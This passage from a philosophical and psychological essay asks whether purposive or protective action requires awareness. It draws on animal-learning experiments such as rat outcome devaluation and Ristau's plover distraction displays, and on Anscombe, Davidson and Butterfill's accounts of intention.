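The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux applies a similar distinction to emotion. He spent much of his career studying how a tone that has come before electric shocks makes a rat freeze. This response depends on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. He once described the circuits involved as the brain's fear system, but he now argues that they detect threats and organise defences, while the feeling of fear depends mainly on circuits in the cortex. In 2016 he and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine proposed this as a two-system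 framework.

In experiments, threatening faces shown too briefly for people to report seeing them can still produce amygdala activity and sweating, without reported fear. Conversely, in 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues had three patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides inhale carbon dioxide, and all three panicked. These results suggest that some defensive responses can occur without felt fear, and that fear doesn't always require an intact amygdala. However, as with blindsight, people may be faintly aware of the faces but not confident enough to report them, and carbon dioxide may cause fear by a different route from a snake or a loud noise.

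Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington rejected the framework in 2018. They argue that a single fear system coordinates the freezing, the bodily changes and the feeling. What people say about their fear is an imperfect measure of that system, just as sweating is, so it isn't surprising that the measures sometimes differ. They also worry that treating the feeling as the real fear would lead psychiatrists to neglect what they have learned about treatment from animal research.

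Disagreement between measures of defence and fear is weak evidence for separate systems if the measures are noisy. To show that the systems are separate, LeDoux needs cases in which the defence is strong and the feeling is reliably absent. Even those cases would not show that purposive defence can happen without awareness, because someone can be aware of a danger without fearing it, as when a pedestrian calmly and deliberately steps back from a passing bus.

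### Whether unfelt protection is really purposive

The frog and the patients have different weaknesses as evidence. TN could say whether he saw the boxes, but he knew that he was walking down a corridor and meant to. CB meant to reach the target. Their detours were adjustments within actions they knew they were performing, so they don't show that someone can carry out an entire purposive act unawares. The spinal frog's wiping isn't part of a larger conscious action, but the frog can't tell us what it feels. The case for its feeling nothing rests on a comparison with injured people, which makes that conclusion likely but not certain.

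Even if the frog feels nothing, its wiping is goal-directed. It can reach the acid from different positions, get around obstacles and switch to the other foot when the first fails. One argument that this only looks like purpose is that the adjustments are narrow. The frog responds to acid on its skin, but nothing suggests that it would avoid the paper before being touched. James described the difference as one between obeying present objects and obeying absent ones. In his example, a man who steps away from a rattlesnake is responding partly to a bite that hasn't happened.

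But an intact frog's behaviour can be inflexible too. It recognises food by movement, so it may starve among dead flies or snap at the waving tentacles of a slug. Few people would conclude from this that frogs never hunt on purpose. Flexibility also comes in degrees, so it is hard to see how adding a little more could turn apparent purpose into real purpose.

James's contrast suggests that a better test is whether anything in the frog represents the result. The acid, the position of the leg and the touch of an obstacle seem enough to explain the wiping, without any internal state that represents clean skin. If purpose requires representing the outcome, these experiments give no reason to think that the spinal frog wipes for a purpose. If goal-directedness is enough, it does, whether or not it feels anything.

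Neither answer identifies experience as what is missing. The spinal frog probably lacks experience, but it also seems unable to use information about the acid for anything except wiping, so we can't tell from the frog whether purpose requires experience or more flexible use of information. Separating the two would require a creature that uses information about a threat flexibly, remembers it and plans around it without experiencing it. Block imagined a case like this but didn't know of a real one. CB doesn't qualify, because within two seconds he could no longer use the information.

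## Whether an animal represents what it protects

The spinal frog's wiping doesn't require an internal state that represents clean skin. By contrast, psychologists have shown that when a rat presses a lever for food, its pressing can depend on a representation of the food. They can in principle test protective acts the same way, but this is harder because a protective act succeeds when something doesn't happen.

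### Working for food that has gone bad

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set two criteria that an animal's act must meet before anyone explains it by a belief and a desire:

- *Belief:* The animal acts because it believes that the act causes a certain outcome. If the act stops causing the outcome, the animal should stop doing it.
- *Desire:* The animal acts because it wants that outcome. If the outcome loses its value, the animal should stop.

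Both criteria concern how behaviour changes, so an experimenter can apply them without knowing whether the animal experiences anything.

Christopher Adams and Dickinson had already published a test of the second criterion in 1981. The method, *outcome devaluation*, has three steps:

1. *Training:* Hungry rats learn to press a lever that delivers one kind of food. They also get another kind, which arrives whatever they do.
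2. *Devaluation:* With no lever present, some of the rats eat the food they had worked for and then receive an injection that makes them ill. The other rats become ill after eating the free food.
3. *Test:* The lever returns, but pressing it delivers nothing.

Rats that had been ill after eating the food they worked for pressed the lever less than the other rats. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

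The test works only because the lever delivers no pellets. If it had delivered them, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing leads to a food they dislike. No rat had ever experienced that, so to press less, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. If the sight of the lever had simply triggered pressing, the rats would have pressed as much as before.

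With enough practice, a rat's pressing becomes a habit. Adams found in 1982 that rats still responded to devaluation after 100 rewarded presses, but not after 500. Steinfeld and Bouton describe recent evidence suggesting that a habit can also turn back into an act that depends on its outcome. Someone watching the rat press would see no difference between the two. Psychologists usually call an act "goal-directed" only if it passes the devaluation test, a narrower sense than the one in which the spinal frog's wiping is goal-directed.

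Donahoe and Burgos make clear in *Behavior analysis and revaluation* that the link rats make between the press and its outcome is inferred from these findings. Perhaps the chamber arouses an appetite that makes the rat press, and the illness weakens that appetite. Later experimenters addressed this possibility by having rats push a single pole to the left for one food and to the right for another. When one food lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. The pole and the chamber were the same for both foods, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the choice.

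Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, mention rats that went from hungry to thirsty. The change affected how they worked for sugar solution only if they had drunk it while thirsty before. An experimenter who didn't know this might conclude that rats without this experience weren't acting for the solution, when they just hadn't discovered what it was worth to them. Similarly, rats with a new aversion to sugar solution kept pressing for it until they encountered it again. Butterfill (2001) uses this experiment in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* to argue that purposive action doesn't require awareness of reasons.

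### Chicks that chased their food away

The belief criterion calls for a different test, in which the experimenter changes what the act causes. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a food bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as fast. The bowl drew away when a chick ran towards it and caught up when the chick ran away. The chicks never properly learned to run away. They kept chasing the food and got it only about 30% of the time.

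The sight of food seems to have drawn the chicks in Hershberger's runway towards it. If they had run because they believed running would bring them to the food, they should have dropped that belief in the runway. Yet anyone who saw a chick run to a bowl in a farmyard would say it was running in order to eat.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that 30% might be enough success to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food. The experimenters then gave food after the signal only if the pigeon did not peck at it. The pigeon pecked and got no food, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

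The pigeon resumed pecking when *not* pecking brought food. If it had believed that pecking brought food, it should have been most inclined to peck after pecking had done so. This is only one bird, though Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely. Its behaviour is good evidence that the pecking didn't depend on a belief about what pecking caused, but we can infer little from it about other things pigeons do. Rats do learn to press a lever less when pressing cancels food.

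Allen and Bekoff also wanted researchers to pay more attention to an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson answer that this makes it too easy to see reasoning where there is none. Natural selection has fitted animals' behaviour to their usual surroundings, so even behaviour that involves no belief or desire will look rational there. The only way to tell the difference is to put the animal in a situation where its usual behaviour no longer works. Hershberger did this with chicks in a runway, and the same reasoning applies to a plover that leads a fox away from its eggs.

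### Preventing a shock

When a rat presses a lever to avoid an electric shock, its reward is that no shock comes. This puzzled psychologists who thought that rewards strengthen behaviour, because there is no event after a successful press to strengthen it. The lack of an event also makes it harder to say what outcome the rat might represent. The rat could be pressing to prevent a shock, to feel less afraid, or to produce a sound that it has come to associate with safety.

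Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014), in *Free-operant avoidance behavior by rats after reinforcer revaluation using opioid agonists*, adapted the devaluation test to this problem. Making a rat ill after a shock would hardly make the shock less worth avoiding, so they used painkilling drugs instead:

1. *Training:* Rats learned to press a lever to avoid shocks. No signal warned them that one was coming.
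2. *Revaluation:* With the lever removed, one group of rats received shocks while under the influence of morphine. A comparison group had morphine and shocks at separate times. Other rats went through the same procedure with amphetamine, which also dulls pain.
3. *Test:* The lever returned. The rats received no drugs and no shocks.

Rats that had felt the shocks under either drug pressed less than the comparison rats. They had never prevented one of these milder shocks by pressing the lever, so they must have combined what they had learned about pressing with what they had since learned about the shock. If so, a rat's avoidance can depend on how bad it now considers the event it is preventing.

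But the rats might also have become less afraid of the chamber. In a companion study, *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* (2014), Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues found that rats pressed more when shocks were more frequent, as one would expect if fear of the chamber drives the pressing. So a rat whose shocks had hurt less might press less without representing a shock at all. An experiment like the one with the pole could rule this out if, for example, pushing left prevented one kind of unpleasant event and pushing right prevented another.

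The companion study also tested whether rats press in order to hear a sound that means safety. Rats had two levers that both prevented shocks, but only one also produced a five-second sound. They preferred that lever, and switched when the experimenters moved the sound to the other. The researchers then made the sound more attractive by playing it to rats under morphine. If the rats were pressing to hear the sound, they should have pressed more from the start of the next session. But during the first ten minutes, when pressing produced no sound, they pressed no more than the comparison rats. They pressed more only once the sound came back. Fernando and colleagues conclude that the sound strengthened a habit and wasn't the goal of the pressing.

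Later experiments complicate this. Male rats seemed to press for a safety signal after moderate training but not after long training, and females did not seem to do so after either. So one rat may press to prevent something and another from habit, even though pressing protects both equally well.

In all these experiments, the rat protects only itself. It can do that by representing the shock, without representing its own body as the thing it protects. An animal that protects something else, such as an egg, might represent the threat, the egg, both or neither.

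### How an egg looks to a goose

When an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, the goose stretches out her neck, puts her bill over the egg and rolls it back in, moving her bill from side to side when the egg wobbles. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported in 1938 that geese also retrieve wooden eggs and other roundish objects. When someone removed the egg partway through, the goose often kept pulling her bill back to the nest, but without the sideways movements. The sideways movements seem to respond to the feel of the egg, while the pull continues to the end once it has started.

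When a goose retrieves an egg, her behaviour has the function of protecting it. But she seems to represent the egg as something like "roundish thing near the nest", not as an egg, let alone as her own.

An animal that retrieves the wrong object may still represent what it protects. A firefighter who mistakes a doll for a child and carries it out of a burning house is still trying to save a child. But he would put the doll down once he felt how light it was, because he has many ways of telling a doll from a child. Some animals seem to rely on a single cue. Ants protect their nest from disease by carrying out dead nestmates, and they will also carry out a live one dabbed with oleic acid, which dead ants give off. They do this even when the live ant struggles, so it is hard to see in what sense they have taken it for a dead one.

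*On aims and methods of cognitive ethology* notes that in 1951 Tinbergen called it "idle to either claim or to deny" that animals have subjective experiences, since nobody can observe them. But we can investigate under what description a goose acts, without asking what she experiences, by finding out which differences between objects affect her behaviour. The philosopher John Searle thought such outward evidence could never fully settle how an animal represents an object, but it can rule out some answers.

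In 1960 Wolfgang Schleidt and colleagues reported that turkey hens they had deafened killed their own newly hatched chicks. A brooding hen attacks small animals that move near the nest, and apparently only the sound of peeping stops her from attacking a chick. The function of these attacks is to protect the chicks, but the deaf hens attacked the chicks themselves. A hearing hen may also recognise her chicks in other ways after caring for them for a while, but at first she seems to spare them only because they peep.

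A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size and defend the nest that contains it. Many of the cuckoo's victims can recognise a strange egg and throw it out, yet they accept the chick. In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem suggested that accepting whatever hatches may be safer than learning to recognise chicks. If a warbler learned what its chicks look like from its first brood, and that brood was a cuckoo, it would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life. Some Australian fairy-wrens do abandon certain cuckoo chicks, which shows that some small birds can tell the difference.

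The warbler might therefore protect the cuckoo as "the chick in this nest", which is accurate. Or it might mistake the cuckoo for its own offspring, like a couple whose hospital gave them the wrong baby. The couple would react to a blood test showing the baby was not theirs, but it is hard to think of any observation that would show the warbler had the idea of offspring and had misapplied it. This favours the simpler description, that the warbler protects the cuckoo as the chick in its nest.

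Some philosophers have gone further and argued that we shouldn't attribute any content to an animal's beliefs because we can't specify it. *Attributing Intentional States to Animals* (1989) finds this argument poorly supported. For example, nobody can give the exact content of whatever state controls the goose's egg retrieving, but experiments show that it has to do with roundness and closeness to the nest, not who laid the egg.

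### The wasp that always checked her burrow

People often repeat stories about animals this mechanical, not always accurately. In the best known, a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version, she will do this forty times without ever skipping the inspection. Writers on the mind, including Dennett, have used her as the model of a creature that looks intelligent but isn't.

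*The Sphex story* (2013), by the philosopher Fred Keijzer, traces the story to the nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported a wasp that repeated the inspection about forty times. But Fabre also tested wasps from another colony, which dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Most later accounts leave this out. Keijzer warns that the anecdote survived because it suited an argument, not because anyone had checked it.

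Even a wasp that keeps repeating her burrow inspection isn't clearly stupid, since inspecting may protect her young and an intruder could have entered since she last looked. We would need an experiment to tell whether she repeats the inspection because she represents a possible intruder or because arriving with a cricket triggers it. Counting repetitions isn't enough, just as counting lever presses can't show whether a rat is pressing out of habit.

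### Ristau's plovers

The plover's broken-wing display looks so clever that it can lead people to the opposite mistake of assuming the bird understands what it is protecting. The bird drags a wing and may also call or flash brightly marked feathers, according to Stanford University's *Distraction Displays*.

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and shows what it thinks only if we know what it wants. A plover that flutters away from its nest may want to save its eggs and think a fox will follow, or it may want to escape and think the eggs are lost. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), Bennett therefore argues that single episodes can't be interpreted, and that researchers have to see how an animal responds to a whole range of situations.

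In the 1980s the psychologist Carolyn Ristau did this with piping plovers and Wilson's plovers on American beaches. She adopted what Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Her hypothesis was that the bird wants to lead an intruder away from its young and does what is needed, within limits, to achieve this. People played the intruders, and she varied what they did:

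- *Following:* In almost all of the 45 or so displays she analysed, anyone who followed the bird would have ended up further from the nest. The birds watched the intruder as they went. When the intruder didn't follow, they often came back or displayed more vigorously.
- *Looking:* Someone walked past the nest at a distance, looking either towards the dunes where it was or out to sea. The birds tended to stay off the nest longer when the person looked towards the dunes.
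- *Threatening:* One person came close to the nest and behaved as if searching for it, while another, dressed differently, walked past further away. When both later walked past at the same distance, the birds reacted more strongly to the one who had come close.

Older reports provide similar evidence. Davis (1990), in *Evolution of Distraction Display Behavior in Birds*, repeats one about a killdeer, another kind of plover, that flew into the faces of cows and horses grazing too near its nest but pretended to be injured when a dog came. This makes sense, since a cow has no interest in catching an injured bird. But Davis also cites wheatears that went on displaying after their nest and eggs had been removed, and a ringed plover that displayed over a strange egg in its nest. The wheatears seem to resemble rats that press a lever for food they no longer want, but whether the comparison holds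 depends largely on whether the birds had noticed that the eggs were gone and how long they kept displaying.

### Four explanations of the broken wing

At least four explanations of the display are still in use. They differ in what they take the display to depend on, and so in what would count against them:

| Explanation | What the display depends on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
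| Conflict | Strong urges both to flee and to stay | The bird steers its display by the intruder's movements |
| Evolved rule | Cues such as where the intruder is and where it is looking | The bird drops the display when it no longer protects the eggs, though the cues are the same |
| Goal of leading the intruder away | A representation of the intruder far from the nest | The bird keeps displaying although this brings the intruder closer |
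| Intention to deceive | A representation of the intruder as believing that the bird is hurt | The bird displays just as much to an intruder that knows it is healthy |

The conflict explanation goes back to early students of animal behaviour, who thought that a bird torn between fleeing and staying might thrash about and happen to look injured. This may be how the display began, but it doesn't explain why Ristau's birds nearly always moved in a useful direction and kept watching the intruder. It fits the "rodent run" even less well. In this display a purple sandpiper drags its wings as it runs and looks like a small mammal, an effect that indecision alone seems unlikely to produce.

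In *The broken-wing display across birds and the conditions for its evolution*, de Framond, Brumm and colleagues (2022) used published records and a survey of ornithologists and birdwatchers to identify 285 species in 52 families that perform the display, many more than the shorebirds best known for it. These species are scattered across the family tree of birds, so the display has probably evolved several times. The researchers paired each species with a close relative that apparently doesn't perform the display, and tested whether 16 features of the birds' lives were related to it.

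Eight of the factors were associated with the display. Distance from the equator had the strongest effect. The model estimated that about 34% of species whose ranges stay within 30 degrees of the equator perform the display, compared with about 60% of those whose ranges extend to between 50 and 80 degrees of latitude. This may be because more nest predators in temperate regions hunt by day, when they can see the display. Birds with exposed nests were also more likely to perform it. Some predictions failed. For example, the display was slightly more common in dense vegetation than in the open, and neither the number of eggs nor the lifespan of the species made a difference.

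The pattern suggests that predators have shaped the display, which would be hard to explain if the display were only a side effect of conflict. Exposed nests might also lead to more frights and so more conflict, but that wouldn't explain why the display works so well. An obvious weakness, which de Framond and colleagues acknowledge, is that a species may perform the display without anyone having recorded it. Their results held for better-studied birds alone, except for a link with mobbing predators. But the study is about the display's function, which doesn't depend on whether the birds represent a goal or follow a rule.

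An evolved rule could also explain Ristau's results, perhaps something like "stay in the intruder's view, on the side away from the nest, and display harder if the gap widens". A second rule could make the bird more cautious when eyes point towards it. The bird could learn to fear a person who has come too close without any idea of what that person might do to the eggs. Stieg (2011), in *The Intentionality of Plover Cognitive States*, argues that plovers' complex and flexible behaviour, along with their use of what they represent, justifies attributing intentionality to them. Veit (2025), in *Comparative Consciousness Research in Ecological Context*, also uses Ristau's research to link intentionality to the complexity of an animal's way of life. They may well be right that plovers have states that are about the intruder, but Heyes and Dickinson would expect a good rule, as well as a goal,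 to produce flexible behaviour in the wild.

Separating the two explanations would require an experiment on plovers like Hershberger's on chicks. A person could approach the nest whenever the bird displayed and retreat whenever it sat still. A bird that displays in order to lead the person away should stop displaying, at least to that person, whereas a bird that follows a fixed rule should continue even though displaying brings the person closer. But a bird that stopped only gradually might just be losing a habit that no longer worked.

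A devaluation test would address that. Conservation workers put wire cages over piping plover nests that let the birds through but keep foxes out. Suppose a plover watched a fox try and fail to get through the wire, without having a chance to display. If the bird represents what the fox might do to the eggs, it should display less the next time that fox approaches. It might also display less because it had become less afraid of the fox. To rule this out, the experimenters could remove the cage in front of the bird, and if it represents the danger to the eggs, its displays should return at once. Nobody seems to have tried either experiment.

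To intend to deceive, the bird would also have to aim at making the fox believe something false, whereas a bird that aims only to lead the fox away needs only to learn that foxes follow when it drags a wing. Ristau's experiment with gaze comes closest to testing this, but where a person looks is itself a visible cue. It would be stronger evidence if a plover flew off strongly in full view of one intruder, then feigned injury not to that intruder but to another that had arrived too late to see it fly. Even then, the bird might only have learned which intruders are worth displaying to. The plovers' known behaviour gives some support to the view that they aim to lead intruders away, though not enough to exclude the possibility that they merely follow a good rule, and almost none to the view that they intend to deceive.

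## Intention and knowing what one is doing

On the intention-only version of the awareness requirement, intending to protect something requires awareness, but having a purpose does not. People such as guards are a better test of this version than a plover leading a fox away, because they can say what they are doing and why.

### The question "Why?"

In *Intention*, the philosopher Anscombe (1957) defined an intentional action as one to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If someone asks a guard why he is locking a gate, he might say that he wants to keep burglars out, or that he has no particular reason. Either way he accepts the question, so he is locking the gate intentionally. He rejects the question if he says, "I did not know I was doing that."

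Suppose a fugitive has hidden in the guard's building. A man who wants to kill the fugitive comes to the door, sees the guard and leaves. The guard has protected the building and the fugitive by the same act of standing there. If we ask why he is guarding the building, he says it's his job, but if we ask why he is protecting the fugitive, he says he didn't know he was. So his act is intentional under the description "guarding the building" but not under the description "protecting the fugitive".

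An act can also be intentional under several descriptions at once. In Anscombe's main example, a man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, which fills a house's tank with contaminated water, which poisons the people inside. If he is doing this to poison them, each later description gives the intention behind the earlier ones. The guard turns a key, locks the gate, keeps burglars out and protects the paintings, and he can explain each step by the next.

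Knowledge alone doesn't make an act intentional under a description. Anscombe also imagines that the man pumping the water knows it is poisoned but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. This gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so it isn't the kind of answer that would make the poisoning intentional. Similarly, a guard who learns about the fugitive, shrugs and stays at his post protects him knowingly but not intentionally. But if the guard also sends the killer to the wrong address, he probably does care about the fugitive, even if he says he doesn't.

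Anscombe also holds that an agent can't do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the first will fail to bring about the second. Someone might point out to the guard that the wall beside the gate has collapsed and that burglars can walk in. If he agrees and locks the gate anyway, he isn't locking it to keep them out, though he may be doing it to follow the rules or to look busy.

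### Knowing without looking

On Anscombe's account, people know *without observation* what they are doing intentionally. This is usually compared to knowing whether your knee is bent, which you can normally tell without looking. A guard may need to look at the doors to do his job well, but he doesn't need to watch himself to know that he is guarding a building.

This is puzzling because what he is doing includes events outside his body. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, discusses Anscombe's example of someone painting a wall yellow. The painter presumably has to look at the wall to know that it is turning yellow. But Anscombe refuses to divide his action into an intention he knows without looking and a remainder he learns about by looking. To open a window is to make the window open, so knowing that one is opening it must include knowing that it is opening.

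She illustrates her alternative, which she calls *practical knowledge*, with a shopping list. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, but the shopper corrects it by changing what is in the basket. Like the shopper's list, an agent's knowledge of what he is doing guides the action, and if the two don't match, the mistake is in the action.

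In another of Anscombe's examples, someone directs the construction of a building entirely by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving reports. If the workers carry out the orders, he knows what they are building because he decided it. Anscombe admits that he would need superhuman imagination. Another obvious difficulty is that the workers might ignore him.

Anscombe denies that calling an action intentional attributes to it an extra accompanying feature, such as a special feeling. A guard absorbed in a crossword can say at once, when asked, that he is guarding the building, although he wasn't thinking about it. So being aware of what one is doing, in her account, means having that information available for report and reasoning. She gives no argument that intention also requires conscious experience.

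### Carbon copies and sandbags

In the 1970s Davidson argued that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. He imagined a writer pressing hard on a page to make ten carbon copies at once. The writer doesn't know, or believe with any confidence, that he is succeeding. But if he is producing ten legible copies, Davidson says, he is certainly doing so intentionally. Davidson also gave the example of a man who writes a will to provide for his children and doubts to the end of his life that it will work.

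A man stacks sandbags across his doorway as a river rises. He doubts that they will hold, but they do. It seems natural to say that he protected his house intentionally, although at the time he neither knew nor believed that he was protecting it.

Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, sees an even more serious problem. Nobody can know something that isn't true, and while the water is still rising, it isn't yet settled whether the house will stay dry. So it seems that even a confident man couldn't know he was protecting the house.

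It is even harder to know whether one has succeeded in protecting something. The writer can count his copies when he has finished, but after a quiet night a guard may never find out whether his presence kept anyone away.

One reply on Anscombe's behalf is that someone can be doing something, and know it, even if he never finishes, as when a car hits him halfway across a street. Kneer accepts this for crossing a street but not for actions that count as happening only if they succeed, such as killing a fly. Guarding is like crossing a street, since a guard was still guarding the building even if thieves got in. Protecting is more like killing a fly, since a man whose sandbags fail to keep a flood out of his house was only trying to protect it.

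Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, looks for the argument behind Davidson's examples and finds two premises:

1. To know that you are making ten copies, you have to know that there will be ten copies in the end.
2. You can do something intentionally without knowing that you will succeed.

It follows that you can make ten copies intentionally without knowing that you are making them. Stathopoulos argues that both premises can be doubted. One could reject the first by saying that we don't achieve successes of this kind intentionally. On this view, a runner intentionally takes part in a race, and winning is only a possible result. One could reject the second by saying that anyone who is making ten copies intentionally does know that they will come out. If success is just luck, the case is like picking the winning lottery number, which nobody does intentionally.

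The lottery comparison doesn't fit the sandbags very well, because the man's effort and skill affected whether they held. The suggestion about the runner fits better. On that view, the man intentionally stacked sandbags to protect his house, and the protection was the result. But we would then have to deny that he protected the house intentionally, which is odd to say of someone who worked all afternoon to do that.

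Kneer proposes that we judge such knowledge in hindsight. Once the house has stayed dry, we can say that the man's earlier belief was true and that he knew. He also holds that facts the believer can't identify, such as the reliability of his method, can justify a belief. This might answer the worry about the future, but it is less clear how it would help with a man who doubted that the sandbags would hold.

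Many philosophers have weakened Anscombe's claim that an agent acting intentionally knows what is actually happening. In Özaltun's survey of these attempts, some require the agent to know only what he intends or is trying to do, and others require only some true beliefs about his action. Özaltun defends the original claim. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on Anscombe's argument, concludes that knowledge of one's act isn't strictly required.

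Davidson himself accepted that an agent knows what he is doing under *some* description, and *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* (Hunter, 2015) questions the standard view that Davidson and Anscombe disagreed about this kind of awareness. The man with the sandbags knows that he is stacking them and what he is stacking them for. If he knew neither, we wouldn't say that he intended to protect the house. Someone who intends to protect a thing therefore needs to be aware of it, and of his act as something that might keep it safe, but he doesn't need to know that the act averts the threat.

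### Intention without words

Anscombe thought that animals have intentions, although they can't express them. If she is right, having an intention doesn't require being able to answer the question "Why?", since no animal can do that. Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, quotes her description of a cat that crouches and slinks along with its eye fixed on a bird. We say that the cat is slinking because it is stalking the bird. In her view, this is justified because the cat perceives the bird and we can describe its movements in terms of something further that it is doing.

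She also held that an animal's act can be intentional under one description and not another. Richter (2020), in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, discusses her example of a bird that lands on a twig to peck at seed, not knowing that someone has smeared the twig with bird-lime, a glue for catching birds. The bird intentionally lands on the twig but not in the bird-lime. Its position is much like that of the guard with the fugitive, except that the bird can't tell us what it didn't know.

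Marcus goes further and argues that the cat must know it is stalking. It slinks when it could scramble, and keeps out of the bird's sight, *because* it is stalking. He contrasts the cat with the heart's right ventricle, which pumps blood into an artery in order to get it to the lungs but doesn't act on anything it knows. He thinks animals can't judge which ends are worth pursuing, or form an intention now and act on it only later.

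The contrast with the heart is clear enough, but a homing torpedo also adjusts its route to its target, and it probably knows nothing. Marcus would answer that the cat perceives the bird and so has knowledge to act on. But then the cat's adjustments aren't enough on their own, and his argument depends on whether perception gives the cat knowledge or only a signal that steers it.

Richter thinks we can often simply see what an animal intends. He rejects the suggestion that we have to work it out from what is good for its species, since a dog may plainly be trying to eat chocolate, which can poison dogs. This is a good objection, but we can misjudge what an animal intends, as happened with Hershberger's chicks.

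If Anscombe is right about the cat, intention can't require the ability to report what one is doing. At most, it requires that the animal be able to use information about its target to guide what it does next. A plover would then satisfy the intention-only version more easily, though it would still have to be displaying in order to lead the fox away and not just following a rule.

### Two kinds of purposive action

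A person can also act for a purpose without thinking about whether the action makes sense. Butterfill distinguishes actions that happen because they are in fact reasonable from actions that happen because the agent sees them as reasonable. Suppose you notice the last bus is about to leave, and you run. You may not know whether you were hoping to reach the bus in time or for the driver to see you and wait. Butterfill thinks your running is purposive even if you had no particular reason in mind.

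He develops the distinction through a dispute between two imaginary philosophers, the Mentalist and the Teleologist. Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. There could be several good reasons for buying them. She might like lilies, or she might dislike lilies but enjoy being given flowers. The Mentalist and the Teleologist disagree about what makes one of these Ashwin's reason:

| Step | Mentalist | Teleologist |
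|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ashwin intends to cheer Sarah up. | Ashwin intends to cheer Sarah up. |
| 2 | He acts on the belief that she likes lilies. | Her liking lilies is a condition for his action to succeed in the normal way. |
| 3 | So her liking lilies is among his reasons. | So her liking lilies is among his reasons. |
| 4 | So her liking lilies is a condition for his action to succeed in the normal way. | So the belief he acts on is that she likes lilies. |

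The Mentalist and the Teleologist can agree about every line and still disagree about which lines explain the others. The Mentalist holds that Ashwin's state of mind determines his reasons, while the Teleologist holds that the function of his action does. If the Teleologist follows Millikan, "the normal way" is the way earlier actions of this kind succeeded, so what matters is that buying lilies used to cheer people up because they liked lilies. The Teleologist doesn't need a theory of belief, so the fourth step is optional on that view.

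Butterfill argues that each of them is right about a different kind of action. He thinks the Mentalist must require an agent to see his reasons *as* reasons. Acting because of a belief isn't enough. A man might favour a subordinate because he believes she is rich, even though he thinks rich people are never impressed by favours. His belief causes his behaviour, but her wealth isn't his reason for it. Rats probably can't see reasons as reasons, so if a rat ever acts purposively, the Mentalist's explanation doesn't cover every purposive action.

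Butterfill's evidence comes from the rats that kept pressing a lever for sugar solution until they discovered their new aversion to it. He argues that if they had merely associated the lever with the solution, they should have pressed less as soon as they were averse to it. But a simple habit would also have kept them pressing, and a nasty taste straight after a press might have broken the habit.

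A better-controlled experiment by Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson in 1991 avoids this problem. They let some rats taste the food again away from the lever. Those rats later pressed less even though pressing now produced nothing, so a bad taste after a press can't explain the change. Butterfill admits that he leaves out the controls used in the real experiments, and that someone may yet find an explanation based on associations.

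Butterfill uses an example to show that the Teleologist's explanation has exceptions too. Tom wants to impress his passenger, Ayesha, and recklessly overtakes another car although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Butterfill says that this is purposive but irrational. The Teleologist can't explain it, because the only reasons she attributes to Tom are the conditions under which his action would normally succeed, and these always favour the action.

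This half of the argument is more vulnerable. Anscombe's condition implies that Tom can't be overtaking to impress Ayesha if he really accepts that overtaking won't impress her. Perhaps he half believes that it will, or overtakes to feel daring. The Teleologist could explain either. Butterfill could reply that people sometimes act against their better judgement. But they usually get something else out of it, such as the pleasure of a second dessert. If the objection succeeds, Butterfill hasn't shown that seeing one's reasons as reasons makes an action a different kind of action. The rats would still be evidence that purposive action doesn't require seeing one's reasons as reasons.

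However, being aware of a reason is different from being aware of a goal. Both columns of the table begin with what Ashwin intends, and the person running for the bus knows that he wants to catch it. A father who grabs his daughter's hood at the kerb knows that he is keeping her out of the traffic, but he may not know whether he reacted to the speed of a car or to the way she leaned forward. Butterfill's argument therefore counts against requiring awareness of reasons but leaves open whether a purposive agent must be aware of its goal.

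### Goals that people may not know they have

Some psychologists claim that people can pursue goals without being aware of them. In 2001 John Bargh and colleagues gave students word-search puzzles. Some students' puzzles included words related to achievement, such as "win" and "strive", a technique psychologists call *priming*. These students found more words in later puzzles than students whose first puzzle had contained neutral words.

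In another experiment, the students had to make words from letter tiles until a voice over an intercom told them to stop. A hidden camera showed that 57% of those who had seen achievement words carried on after the instruction, compared with 22% of the others. In a third experiment, about protecting a shared resource, students who had first read words about cooperation put more fish back into an imaginary lake that would otherwise run short.

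In 2010 Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts reviewed findings like these and suggested an explanation. On their account, a word brings to mind an outcome, such as doing well, and a person who also associates that outcome with something good starts working towards it without having decided to. In an experiment that Aarts, Custers and Hans Marien published in 2008, volunteers saw words about physical effort too briefly to read them. They squeezed a handgrip harder if pleasant words had appeared with the effort words.

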